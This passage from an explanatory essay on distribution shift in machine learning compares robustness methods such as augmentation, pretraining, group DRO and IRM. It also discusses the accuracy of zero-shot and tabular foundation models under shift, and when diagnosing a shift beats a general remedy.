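The best evidence against matching comes from Jeon and colleagues, who compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target datasets. They created 165 of the pairs from five collections of images by controlling which attributes appeared together. The other three pairs came from real collections of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples. They found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one.

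The two most effective remedies, augmentation and pretraining, were also the least specialised. Augmentation makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating them or altering their colours. In pretraining, a network first learns from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The table shows average accuracy on the target data.

| Method | Controlled pairs, no pretraining | Controlled pairs, pretrained | Real datasets, no pretraining | Real datasets, pretrained |
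|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (average of four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Every method in the table uses a ResNet18 network. Pretraining improved ordinary training by 19 points on the controlled pairs, far more than group DRO or IRM did. It also improved all the other trained methods in the study.

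The case for augmentation is weaker than the researchers suggest. Without pretraining, all four augmentation methods scored below ordinary training on the real datasets, although the researchers write that both remedies significantly improve robustness there. On the controlled data, augmentation also raised accuracy when source and target had the same distribution, so part of its benefit comes from improving the model generally rather than from protecting it against shifts specifically.

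These results conflict with WhyShift less than they seem to. In the controlled pairs, changing a heart's colour doesn't change its label, so a single model could in principle be right about every image in both source and target. Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be less common in images because people label them by looking at the same pixels the model receives. But in a table of census data, two people with identical entries may have different chances of a high income because one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico. Unless the table includes something that explains the difference, augmentation cannot produce a model that is right about both.

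### What broad training leaves behind

Some models are trained on so much data that people use them without further training, called zero-shot use. Jeon and colleagues tested seven such models, including GPT-4o and CLIP, which matches images to descriptions. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the controlled datasets, about the same as pretrained ResNet18 with ordinary training. On the three real datasets they averaged 32%, about half of what pretrained ResNet18 scored.

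The failures were uneven. GPT-4o classified 52% of the wildlife photographs correctly and 26% of the satellite images. On tissue samples, where the only question is whether there is a tumour, it scored 58%, not far above guessing. On one set of simple drawings, the accuracy of another model, LLaVA-1.5, ranged from 49% to 86% depending on how the researchers worded the question. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But the pattern is a useful warning, because testing the models only on the controlled images would not have revealed these failures.

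More recently, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular models on three TableShift tasks. These models were pretrained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies the labelled source cases along with the new ones, and the model makes its predictions without changing its parameters.

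According to the researchers, all nine did worse on the target than on the source. The gap in AUC ranged from 0.003 for predicting who votes, where the target was the American South, to 0.060 for predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where source and target differed in household poverty. Models that did better on the source tended to do better on the target too, but their performance didn't drop any less. Pretraining thus seems to have had much the same effect as using a better ordinary model.

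Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables makes models no more robust than pretraining on artificial ones. That comparison is hard to trust because they count a model called TabFM as trained on real data but elsewhere describe its training data as artificial.

The small gaps may also hide a loss of accuracy. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a change in the disease rate alone doesn't affect it. The test in the clinic example has an AUC of 0.85 at both clinics, but the accuracy of the classifier that flags nobody falls from 90% to 60%. In one of the three tasks, predicting whether people repay a loan secured on their home, the repayment rate changes a lot. Gardner and colleagues found that a well-tuned tree model's accuracy fell by 23 points on this task. A pretrained model with a nearly constant AUC could lose a similar amount of accuracy if nobody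 adjusted its threshold.

Broad training can remove some shifts and make others harder to notice. If a network has learned from millions of varied photographs, fewer target images will be unlike anything in its training data. But pretraining can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as a patient's exposure to a disease. This fits Zeng and colleagues' results on the insurance task, where language-model embeddings needed a few labelled target cases to handle the largest concept shifts.

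Diagnosing the shift may also become harder. DISDE and similar methods compare source data with target data, and a hospital that uses a zero-shot model often has no source data. It can still check the model's answers against its own patients' outcomes, but it can't easily tell whether an error comes from unfamiliar inputs or from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) is more targeted, with pretraining designed for changes over time. The model learns from artificial datasets how to make predictions when the data drift. This is still a form of matching, but the developer chooses the kind of shift before pretraining rather than after a diagnosis.

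### The case for a general remedy

The case for a general remedy is stronger than DRO's record might suggest. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* points out that target data are often unavailable during model development, so developers may have no data from which to diagnose the shift. A diagnosis can also be wrong. If the new clinic mistakes a worse laboratory for a higher disease rate, the label-shift correction lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 68%. A better model usually improves performance on many targets at once, as pretraining did for images and tree ensembles did for tabular data.

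A general remedy can even be nearly ideal. Flagging patients who test positive is one point less accurate than the best possible rule at the source clinic, and no rule is more accurate at the new one. A developer who chose this rule from the start would gain almost nothing from being able to tell the clinics apart.

This works because one rule is good at both clinics. It stops working if the laboratory might get worse instead. Flagging everyone who tests positive could then give an error rate as high as 32%, and flagging nobody could give one as high as 40%. A developer who found out which change had happened could keep the error rate to 14% or less. More source data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the test result is the only input and its meaning has changed. Following up a few patients who tested positive would usually help.

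A good general model is still the sensible place to start, particularly for images and before any target data exist. Once the model is in use, the value of diagnosing a shift depends on how much the best responses to the plausible shifts differ and how hard those shifts are to tell apart.
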